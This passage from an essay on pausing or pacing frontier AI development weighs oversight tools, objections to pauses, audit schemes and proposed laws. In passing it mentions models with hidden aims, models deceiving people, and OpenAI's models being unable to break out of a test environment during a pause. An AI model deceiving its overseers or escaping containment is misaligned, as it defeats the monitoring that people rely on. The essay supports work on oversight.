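| Growth stops for six weeks at the start | 29% | 22 |
| Growth stops for the last six weeks | 29% | 26 |
| Growth slips by two or three days | 25% | 26 |
| Engineers finish the tool six weeks early | 29% | 21 |

Finishing early is slightly better than even the best-timed pause, because agents keep working during a pause in growth and still need to be checked. A late pause leaves nearly as many checks undone as no pause at all, because demand has already more than tripled by then. A delay like Anthropic's, as estimated by the AI Futures Project, hardly changes either column.

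Saving six weeks in development helps more than a six-week pause, provided that engineers know how to do it, because the saving can recur. If they learn to build every tool six weeks faster, each later tool also covers 29 percent on arrival, whereas after a single pause the next tool goes back to 25 percent.

Perhaps nobody knows how to build the hardest tools. More staff and computing power can speed up the construction of a monitor, but they may not speed up the discovery of a way to detect a model's hidden aims. A long slowdown is most useful for tools that depend on such a discovery. It has to start early enough to leave time for the discovery, but not so early that researchers have nothing relevant to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models could not yet act as agents or deceive anyone well. Studying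 them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, far longer than Gould and Bostock's 126 days, could greatly reduce the risk.

### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would continue. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which limits what a purely American pause could achieve. Suppose demand for oversight doubles every four months, and a tool designed to meet current demand takes 12 months to build. The tool would normally cover 12.5 percent of demand when finished. A complete six-month stop in capability growth would raise that to 35 percent. A 12-month stop would raise it to 100 percent but use up the American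 lead.

Amodei wants to slow AI development but considers stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. By contrast, Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause research now to show that it is serious, then negotiate. Research would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as was safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, but thinks Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself.

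Even if rivals continue, a pause can protect people from the company that pauses. For example, OpenAI's models could not break out of a test environment while OpenAI had stopped testing them.

Progress could also rebound after a pause in training. Researchers keep finding better methods while a training run waits, so the eventual model may make a bigger jump than testers are used to. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) therefore proposes letting training continue but delaying use. A developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model, and staff could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed. The period might start at ten days and rise to ninety. Testers would then see every step in the model's development, and the auditor would know if the developer swapped in another version.

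wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the reverse: investors would lose confidence and progress might never restart, which would cost humanity the benefits of superintelligence. A pause can't both rebound fully and end progress for good, so the two objections apply to different pauses. A rebound is more likely after a short one, when staff and money are still in place. The longer the pause, the more seriously one has to take the loss of investment. OpenAI's eleven days are far too short to test this.

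A delay would also lead to more deaths if AI would otherwise have produced cures sooner. Amodei takes this seriously, having lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. The harm depends on which work stops, however. Anthropic's delay leaves its current models on sale, so they can continue to help with medical research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. Customers would wait longer for better models but could use current models much more.

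Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company is really pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Evaluators with employee-level access could answer that. Larsen and Dean want companies to log and classify every job on their computers, publish how much computing power goes to each purpose, and have an independent auditor check the figures. They admit that capability research is hard to separate from other research. A company could probably disguise some experiments as safety work, but a huge training run would be much harder to hide.

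### Who decides when to slow down

In July 2026, employees of several AI developers signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In the passage Reece (2026) quotes, they write that society may need the option to gain time, including time to "strengthen oversight". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that companies and governments have to prepare this option in advance, because it will be too late to start once the need is obvious. Amodei notes that competitors face legal obstacles to some kinds of coordination and would need government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for developers to act collectively, combined with government measures.

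Amodei wants a law that blocks the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. This would give developers a reason to build better oversight, because doing so would let them move ahead sooner. He also proposes requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. A government agency could extend the wait.

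OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed tying the limit to oversight even more directly. Developers would agree not to cross common limits until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Larsen and colleagues think the proposal would help, but warn that a developer could game the measure. Pachocki points out that it misses progress made after pretraining.

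Both proposals require someone to judge when oversight is good enough, and nobody yet has a trustworthy measure of what monitors miss. Lifland expects disputes over which models to block, but still wants governments to have the power to block them. A cap on computing power avoids that judgement, because an auditor only has to check how much computing power a company uses and for what. But a company with excellent oversight would face the same cap as a careless one, so it would gain nothing from building better tools. A sensible law might therefore start with a cap, then relax it for developers that meet an oversight standard once researchers have one worth using.
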